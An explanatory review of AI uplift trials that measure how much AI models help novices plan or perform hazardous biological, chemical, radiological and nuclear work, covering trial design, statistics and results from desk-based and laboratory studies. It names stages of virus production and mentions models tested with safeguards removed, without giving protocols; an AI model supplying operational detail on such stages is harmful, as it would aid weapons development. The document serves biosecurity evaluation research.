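# Measuring how much AI helps novices in dangerous fields, and whether maps of prerequisite knowledge could sharpen the measurement

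## What an uplift study measures and what a single score hides

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers have run such experiments with programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. In AI safety, the studies that draw the most attention concern hazardous technical fields, chiefly biology, and many recruit novices, people with little or no training in the field. Governments and AI companies use the results to judge whether a model could enable someone to do serious harm that they could not have done without it.

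The name "uplift study" has stuck, although Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* because some of these studies find no improvement.

### How the comparison works

Suppose researchers give 200 people the same task and allow half of them to use an AI model. The other half, the control group, are not allowed to use it, and their results are used to estimate how the first half would have done without the AI. Researchers have to compare groups because the same person can't make a first attempt both with and without the model.

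That comparison is fair only if the groups are alike at the start. If participants chose their own group, the keener or more technically confident ones might pick the AI, and a gap in results could reflect those traits rather than the AI's help. A randomised controlled trial avoids this by assigning access at random. With enough people, the groups will then be similar in prior knowledge, patience and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. Such a trial usually estimates the effect of *offering* access, since some people in the AI group will barely use the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for such trials, recommends reporting that effect separately from the effect on people who did use the AI.

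The size of any uplift depends on the baseline, which is the tools and information that the control group may use. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a study in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. If the control group could have consulted a human expert, as happens in some studies, the same model would probably have shown less uplift.

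"Baseline" and "uplift" mean different things in different publications. Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" for a reference point that lets readers compare results across studies or over time, and call the comparison inside a single study the control condition. Elsewhere, "baseline" can mean a test that participants take before the experiment begins. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes real abuse of the company's models, "uplift" means how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Case studies of that kind have no control group, so their figures are not comparable with those from a trial.

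When the outcome is simply success or failure, there are two usual ways to express the effect. Write *p*₁ for the success rate with AI and *p*₀ for the rate without it:

- difference in success rates = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- risk ratio = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

The term "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. In an invented example, 10% of the control group and 15% of the AI group succeed, so the difference is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. A rise from 1% to 1.5% has the same ratio but a difference of only half a point. The difference shows how many extra people succeed, which is 5 in every 100 in the first example. The ratio alone does not show this, and it can look dramatic when almost nobody succeeds in either group.

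Both figures are estimates, and small trials make them imprecise. If 10 of 100 people succeeded without the AI and 15 of 100 succeeded with it, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) would be about −4 to +14 percentage points for the difference and 0.7 to 3.2 for the ratio. So the AI might have done nothing, or it might have tripled the success rate. Researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them had a median sample of 110. Anthropic's planning trial had groups of 8 to 10, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In a group that small, one person's result changes the success rate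 by ten points or more. Anthropic's graders instead scored the plans against a detailed rubric, which gives more information about each participant than a pass or a fail.

### Why developers study novices

AI companies run these trials largely because their safety policies depend on the results. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which name the capability thresholds at which a company will apply stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower thresholds concern help to people with little training.

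Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use any such weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A "novice" in this debate can therefore be a science graduate, which is one reason each study's definition matters.

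OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" level in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. A model reaches this level by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and it compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model at this level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It still uses the levels, and reported in a later post on cyber capabilities that it had placed GPT-5.6-Sol at High in that field.

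Amazon's threshold requires more. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a model crosses it if its expert-level, interactive instruction enables "a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what public tools or research would allow.

These wordings are hard to turn into a number. Amazon's "reliably" implies a high success rate without giving one, and the other two do not mention a rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that it is unclear whether OpenAI's High level means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The baselines also differ. A trial that lets its control group use today's internet does not reproduce the tools of 2021, particularly now that AI features have spread into everyday software.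 Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Even if a trial measured a risk ratio of 1.5 precisely, people could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Testing the model alone would cost far less than recruiting people. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them on a written test of virology troubleshooting. Anthropic argues that such results are not enough, because the concern is what a person can do with the model's help, and the fair comparison is with what they could do using the most accessible alternative, the internet. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a similar concern, that misuse could help "people with minimal expertise" recreate biological threats, but adds that access to laboratories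 and materials remains a barrier.

Few companies had published such trials by the middle of 2025. The Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compared, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. (The list left out a trial on biological threats that OpenAI had published in January 2024.)

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats that model and several others as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic now focuses its assessment on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. But a company can treat a model this way out of caution alone. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a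 basic scientific background, which is a weaker claim than saying it had measured uplift. How much help novices get, and with which parts of a task, remains open.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose two novices attempt a harmless task, baking a single loaf from a recipe written for ten. One cannot scale the quantities down. The other manages the arithmetic but cannot feel when the dough has been kneaded enough. Both loaves fail, so both people score zero. An AI model that answers in text will solve the arithmetic in seconds but may help very little with the kneading.

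Suppose every participant in a trial has exactly one of these two gaps, and the AI always closes the arithmetic gap but never the other. Nobody succeeds without the AI, and only the participants with the arithmetic gap succeed with it, so the uplift equals their share of the group. With the same AI and the same task, the measured uplift would be 20 points if one participant in five had that gap and 80 points if four in five did.

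The general rule is a weighted sum. If a share *s*ₖ of the participants has gap *k*, and the AI raises the success rate of those people by *d*ₖ, then

overall effect = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

A trial that reports only the total cannot separate the terms, because many combinations produce the same total. In a group split evenly between the two kinds of baker, a model that fixes only the arithmetic would score 50 points, and so would one that could only coach kneading, perhaps by watching through a camera. Anyone deciding what a safeguard should block would want to know which kind of model they had.

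Pass-or-fail scoring also hides partial help when a person has more than one gap. A baker who lacks both arithmetic and kneading skills may get the arithmetic from the AI, but still ruins the loaf and counts as a case of no uplift. If the next model can also teach kneading, success will seem to arrive all at once, although half of the help was already there. A rubric that gives marks for each part of the work captures some of this, but the published figure is often the total, and two people with the same total may have lost marks on different parts.

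*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect near zero can coexist with large gains for some groups and large losses for others. It recommends planning comparisons between subgroups in advance, for example by prior skill or experience with AI. These comparisons help, but they require more participants. They also may not distinguish between the two bakers, because prior skill is usually recorded as a single level and both bakers might be at the same one.

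The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to generalize a study's results. A new group of people may have a different mix of gaps, a new task may require different knowledge, and a new model may close gaps that the old one left open. The workshop paper therefore treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, and recommends that claims specify the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period. Similarly, one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on untested routes.

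The two bakers' gaps also differ in kind. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as quantities and the order of steps. Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, and people usually gain it by practice or from one another. Examples are the feel of the dough or, in Anthropic's laboratory example, the subtle visual cues a scientist uses to judge how a reaction is going. Anthropic lists tacit knowledge among the reasons its text-based trials are imperfect proxies for the real world. Participants in these trials only write a plan and never have to show that they could carry it out.

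A prerequisite map shows which items of knowledge a person must master before they can learn another, as someone must understand proportions before learning to scale a recipe. With such a map, researchers could describe each participant by a knowledge state, the set of items that person has mastered, and then ask which of the missing items the AI supplied. How much more rigorous could these maps make uplift studies, and would they still help when the missing skill is tacit?

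## Controlled trials at a desk: questions and written plans

In most controlled trials of uplift in hazardous fields, participants answer questions or write plans at a desk, without doing any physical work. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, and they produce text that experts can mark in detail. Detailed marks could show which missing knowledge the AI supplied. How much of this information is published depends on the trial's design, especially the marking.

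### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise run for the research organisation RAND with 15 teams of three. In the main comparison, 12 teams spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack, four with only the internet and eight with one of two AI models as well. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Both models dated from summer 2023, and one refused to answer many detailed questions.

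OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university biology course worked alone. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though comparisons between groups of 25 could have detected only very large effects.

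These results are limited evidence about present models, because the models tested are now about three years old. Walsh (2024) warned within two months that the findings "should not be considered conclusive". Two other authors at RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025), later argued the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, partly from historical examples.

RAND's three extra teams all had a model but differed in background. Two had little experience of either biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third knew AI models very well and had no background in biology, yet it received the highest score of all 15. That score may be somewhat generous, because only four experts rated the plan and they skipped the discussion round that lowered the other teams' marks. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's biology score to diligent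 reading of academic papers during the exercise, not to the model. The ability to read research papers may therefore have mattered more than access to AI. But no team with either background worked without a model, so we don't know how much the AI helped them.

OpenAI's trial had separate scores for five tasks, each a stage of a longer process. On two of them, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, which suggests that the students' gaps were easier to fill at some stages than at others. The marking also depended on prerequisites, so a participant who missed a preliminary step received no points for later steps that relied on it. This is realistic, because failing the first step would have prevented success at the rest, but it hides partial help. If the AI explained only the later steps to such a participant, their score would not change.

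Two other features limit what the scores can show about gaps. OpenAI based each task on a different process and a different biological agent so that no participant would learn a complete pathway. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that the trial did not test whether one person could complete a single project from start to finish. OpenAI also gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their training, the different model or chance.

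OpenAI also scored answers for "completeness", which it described as covering the tacit information needed for key steps. Access to the model raised this score by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, again without statistical significance. But information that a participant can type into an answer is not tacit in the strict sense. OpenAI itself noted that models tend to write at length, whereas people searching the internet often leave out details they have found, so a higher score may only mean that participants wrote down more of the details.

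### Answering questions with the models of 2025

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They defined novices as people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. The AI group could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet, with AI search summaries switched off.

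The 57 participants formed two cohorts that did different work. Ten people without a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), most of them from the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six existing test sets over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on two further sets of long coding tasks, usually one task each. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. The total of 57 is a little misleading, because ten people produced all the answers on six of the eight sets.

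Overall, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The averages below come from two tests of practical laboratory knowledge, one coding task, and the longest task in the trial.

| Test or task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
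| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Expert results were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. The exception was a test of basic molecular biology techniques, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. The novices worked under better conditions, though, so their higher scores do not show that AI made them experts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most sets.

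### Does a ratio of four mislead?

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the trial, argues that the ratio is unimpressive given the underlying accuracies, which were about 5% without AI and 17% with it. It concludes that the novices' competence remained low. This is a fair objection to any ratio calculated from so low a base.

The figure of 4.16 needs correcting because it appears to be an odds ratio, not a risk ratio (the ratio of the two accuracies). Zhang and colleagues report it with the confidence interval of an odds ratio, and the arithmetic fits. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 raises accuracy to about 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the researchers report after statistical adjustment. The risk ratio is therefore about 3.5, and the difference in accuracy is 12 or 13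 percentage points.

That difference amounts to roughly one more correct answer in every eight questions, which is not trivial. The low base is partly due to strict marking. In three of the test sets, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the participant selects every true statement and no false one.

Suppose a question has five statements and participants judge each one independently. Blind guessing would then get the whole question right about 3% of the time. Someone who was right about 55% of the statements would get the whole question right 5% of the time, and someone who was right about 77% would do so 27% of the time. The last two figures almost exactly match the scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Under these assumptions, a fivefold gap in correct answers comes from only a 1.4-fold difference in accuracy on single statements.

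The objection is right about the ratio, but it understates the novices' competence. The ratio depends so heavily on the marking that comparing it with a ratio from another trial would be a mistake. But even the experts answered fewer than a quarter of the questions on the virology test correctly, so a low percentage on that test does not mean low competence. The AI group also did better at every checkpoint on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers.

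### Which gaps the AI seems to have filled

The best clue to where the uplift came from is Long-Form Virology, the one task set on which the AI made no measurable difference. It had the longest time limit, at 13 hours. Before starting, all participants received the published paper that the task depended on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature and left only the work of interpreting one paper. If so, much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from the AI's help with finding and sorting information.

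It is only a clue, because the researchers did not vary who received the paper. The set was a single task that about 15 people attempted, and its instructions accidentally omitted a required section. The results were also mixed across the task's six parts, with the AI group doing better on one and the control group on three.

Participants' own reports fit the idea that they mainly lacked information and explanations. When asked which form of help had been most useful, 35% of responses named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information and only 12% named spotting errors. However, an analysis of participants' written notes estimated that access to AI raised the share of responses containing a major correction by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67. The researchers therefore suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations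 do. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 17% of AI-assisted participants had even one such correction in their notes, so it remains unclear which kind of help mattered most.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On the test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices evidently failed to use some of the models' knowledge. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. So one remaining difficulty was judging which answer to trust, and access to more models did not resolve it.

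Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the back-and-forth between person and model. But a few participants had come across the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. The result is therefore weak evidence that people add something to the AI.

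Stronger models could raise these scores even if novices became no better at using them. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026. That is twice what the assisted novices scored with 2025 models, so a novice who copied the newer model's answers would have done far better.

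Copying also means that a rise in accuracy is not evidence of learning. After one question about pathogens, a participant with AI wrote that it had felt more like finding answers than learning the underlying principles. This makes no difference to the score on a written test, but it could matter a great deal in a laboratory, where Active Site later tested novices. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' degrees but did not test, item by item, what each person knew beforehand. Screening by self-description was also loose, since one participant in the control condition mentioned relying on past laboratory work. The trial can therefore show that AI improved the answers, but not which prerequisites a person lacked or whether the AI taught them.

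### Writing and revising plans

The parts of a plan must fit together, so writing one tests more than answering separate questions can. In the largest trial of this kind, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants wrote plans for fictional attacks, and the comparison group had internet access through an ordinary search engine.

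The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and set a minimum and maximum level of prior education for each field. They checked every applicant by hand and divided those who qualified into three groups.

| Field | Minimum education | Maximum education | No AI, then revision with AI | No AI | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | Unfinished degree in the field | 45 | 47 | 45 |
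| Biological | One college-level course in a relevant life science | Unfinished degree in the field | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | Unfinished physics or related degree with relevant courses | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science | 45 | 44 | 46 |

These groups add up to 531, although the paper gives the total as 527. College-level courses taken at school counted towards the minimum, and the chemical and biological maximums also allowed equivalent work or hobby experience.

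Gupta and colleagues excluded people without any training, whom they judged unable to act on a model's guidance. They excluded people with more training because the test in safety frameworks is whether a model enables someone who could not have posed a threat before. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but this is less convincing, because if experts were spread evenly across the groups, their existing ability would raise scores both with and without AI.

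The limits make the word "novice" precise, and they show how little two trials may have in common. A film graduate who had never taken a college-level biology course could be a novice for Zhang and colleagues but would fall below the minimum for Amazon's biological group. A biology graduate would be above that group's maximum, though Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background. A course count also only narrows the range of prior knowledge and doesn't show which items a person has mastered.

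The three groups let the researchers measure two kinds of help separately. To measure help in creating a plan, which the paper calls generative uplift, they compared the plans of people who had AI from the start with all the plans written without it on the first day. To measure help in revising a plan, which the paper calls revisionist uplift, they gave one group the model on a second day and compared each person's revised plan with the original.

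Before-and-after pairs are useful for studying gaps because the first version shows what a person could do alone and the changes show what that person did next with the AI. The trial collected such pairs from about 178 people, so it could be the richest desk-based record of the gaps that a model closes, but the published results are averages across people.

The comparison is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without AI. The revising group had four more hours and a fresh look at its own work, and either could have improved a plan without any help from the model. The measured gain from revision therefore combines the effect of AI with the effect of a second attempt. The comparison for creating a plan does not have this problem, because both sides worked for six hours.

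At least two technical experts and two experts in operations or security rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Staff first removed phrases that could reveal AI use, and an additional expert reviewed plans whose scores differed widely. The technical experts rated each part of a plan separately for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They were told to assume that all the earlier parts had succeeded.

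Under OpenAI's 2024 rule, by contrast, a participant who failed an early part also lost the points for later parts. That rule better indicates whether the work as a whole would succeed. Amazon's is clearly better for finding out which gaps the AI filled, because it can detect help with a late part even when an earlier part is hopeless.

The trial discarded much of the finer information. Under the guidelines, the technical experts had to account for missing or wrong steps in their ratings, but they did not need to identify those steps or explain why they were missing or wrong. A low score for one part of a plan therefore shows roughly where the problem was, but the missing knowledge could be a single fact or an entire subject.

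Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the scale. This had to hold both for creating plans and for revising them. Only the radiological field met this standard, and the researchers describe the effect there as mainly on the technical quality of plans that people created with AI from the start. In at least one field, the effects on creating and revising were significant but ran in opposite directions.

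The absence of confirmed uplift in the other three fields is weaker evidence of no effect than the size of the trial suggests. Within one field, the main comparison was between roughly 45 plans written with AI and 90 written without, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The correction for multiple comparisons makes smaller effects even harder to detect, and requiring success on both kinds of help makes uplift harder still to confirm. These strict criteria reduce false alarms, but as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake when the purpose is to give early warning.

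The trial also needed a numerical threshold for Amazon's word "reliably". The researchers used the historical success rate of known plots or thefts, and asked whether the experts' average estimates for AI-assisted plans exceeded it. For successful delivery, the threshold ranged from 7% in one field to 55% in another. This definition is testable but odd, because the more often past attempts failed, the lower the success rate that counts as reliable.

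Another result resembles the gap between models and assisted novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. In every field, experts judged that at least 19% of the AI-assisted work they rated contained instruction of expert quality, and in one field 69% did. Yet uplift was confirmed in only one field. Good instruction from a model did not reliably lead to a better plan, and the average scores cannot be used to tell whether participants misunderstood the instruction, ignored it or already knew it.

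In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data and updated its content filters before wider release. In a repeat test, the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original result therefore applies to the earlier model and does not directly estimate what a member of the public could obtain from the released version.

### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers also publish trial results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a new model. Apart from Amazon's trial, the clearest novice result from a developer is still Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, which had 8 to 10 people per group. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In a comparison of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4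 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of rubric scores, not of success rates, so they aren't comparable with a risk ratio. With so few people, the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

Most of the newer trials study experts. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one on writing a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The participants in both were biologists with doctorates. These trials can help show whether a model makes trained people more capable, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it can replace the training a novice lacks.

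According to *Section 2*, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Another summary, the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 for the group with only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no uplift, whereas the error count showed that people were getting closer. But a count treats all errors alike, and someone who avoids seven errors but still makes the same fundamental mistake may be no closer to success.

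Opus 4.6 also did slightly worse on this measure than the older Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 errors. The gap could reflect a real difference between the models or the particular people in each group. Either way, it is a reason not to draw a smooth trend through trials of successive models.

Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers readers to a separate system card for that model and Claude Fable 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, the version in between, MCNAIR found that Anthropic based its conclusion about chemical and biological risk mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour. Red-teamers can discover that a model gives useful or faulty advice, but this does not measure uplift unless a similar group attempts the same task without the model.

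## Controlled trials in a real laboratory

In a laboratory trial, participants carry out physical procedures, and the outcome depends on whether the experiment works. This tests whether a novice can act on good instructions, which desk-based trials do not test. Researchers have published full results from two such trials with novices, one with 10 participants and one with 153. Both compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, using harmless stand-ins for hazardous work.

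### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five, chosen at random, had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and the other five had only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

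| Result | Internet only (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and a chemical test found the protein | 2 | 3 |

Every row favours the AI group, but the groups are far too small to show whether AI helped. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about one time in four. For the last row, a split at least that favourable to AI would occur by chance half the time. With five people in each group, only an almost complete separation, such as five successes against one, could have reached statistical significance.

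The second attempts are also hard to interpret because an expert offered brief help to anyone in either group who got stuck. This help probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues do not think uplift studies should aim for statistical significance. They argue that people vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is so hard to define, that a formal test of whether uplift occurred makes little sense. They would rather study how uplift occurs, by recording the mistakes people make at each stage and closely observing how they use the AI. They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. In their own pilot, failing one day's work ended the attempt, so only four of the ten participants reached the third day on their first try. All four passed it, but nobody knows how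 the other six would have done.

Watching the volunteers revealed a problem that success rates would not have shown. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to written answers from o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but volunteers then complained about sifting through long replies.

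This is a good argument for recording more detail, but a much weaker one for giving up on numbers. "AI helps people recover from a failed first attempt" describes a mechanism, but it is also a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison with people who had no AI. Ten people are too few for that test, though their experience can suggest the claim. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies capture more, other things being equal. They want a few large ones, perhaps run by a consortium, whose findings developers could use to design cheaper tests for later models.

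### 153 novices over eight weeks

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but many probably knew some biology already, since most were undergraduates and about half were in a biological field.

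The trial had 39 sessions of four hours each. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Everyone could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but nobody could post questions or message anyone for help. Network and device filters blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The models were from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks.

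Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly and the production of a harmless virus. Together, these stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was measuring RNA. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no method, and participants could try as many times as they liked.

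Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers with no role in the assessment collected them. Staff then interspersed samples from the two groups before testing them. They took most measurements with instruments, so the results depended less on personal judgement than marks for a written plan would. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the last session, but before they learned the group assignments.

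### What happened

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Five people managed it without AI and four with it.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
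| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The P values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from AI. For the main outcome, P = 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

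Cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059). The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the two-sided test that most trials use would give a P value roughly twice as high, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts (a median of three, against four). These results make a real benefit more plausible, although they aren't independent confirmation, since people who never succeeded also count as slow. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Excluding everyone else partly undoes the random assignment, though, because access to AI may have influenced who kept coming.

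More than half of the novices in the control group learned to keep cells alive using only the internet, although biologists usually think of cell culture as a skill people learn from a mentor.

Because so few people succeeded at most tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five in one statistical model. The model gives each participant a skill level and each task a difficulty level. It also assumes that the AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on data from tasks with many. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) The estimated probability that the AI helped at all was 85.5%.

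The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The raw ratio rests on so few successes that one or two lucky participants can swing it, as Active Site notes in its summary of the trial. The model uses everyone's results on every task, and most of those results slightly favour the AI group.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the upper end of the interval, about 2.6, could ground policy debates that have relied mostly on theory. The figure is useful but narrow, because it concerns average help with a single task. The researchers also chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. A risk ratio also depends on how many people succeed without AI. On the warm-up, where 77.6% of the control group succeeded, the ratio could not have gone above 1.29 even if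 everyone with AI had passed. An average over tasks with such different success rates without AI may not describe any one of them well.

### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, groups of about 75 would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with roughly 14 successes expected in the control group and 31 in the AI group.

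The researchers assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, and 55.3% did. But they also assumed success rates of 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production, where the actual rates were 18.4% and 11.8%. Because a participant had to pass all three, these overestimates compounded in the expected overall success rate. Experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study also overestimated how well participants would do.

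Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, depends heavily on the number of successes. Because five people in the control group completed the core tasks, the AI group would have needed 13 successes for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and even a tripling had only a 73% chance of being detected.

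Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended using procedures that almost nobody can complete without AI, reasoning that a model cannot add much to work people can already do. The core tasks met that condition, but the AI group mostly failed them too, which left very little to compare.

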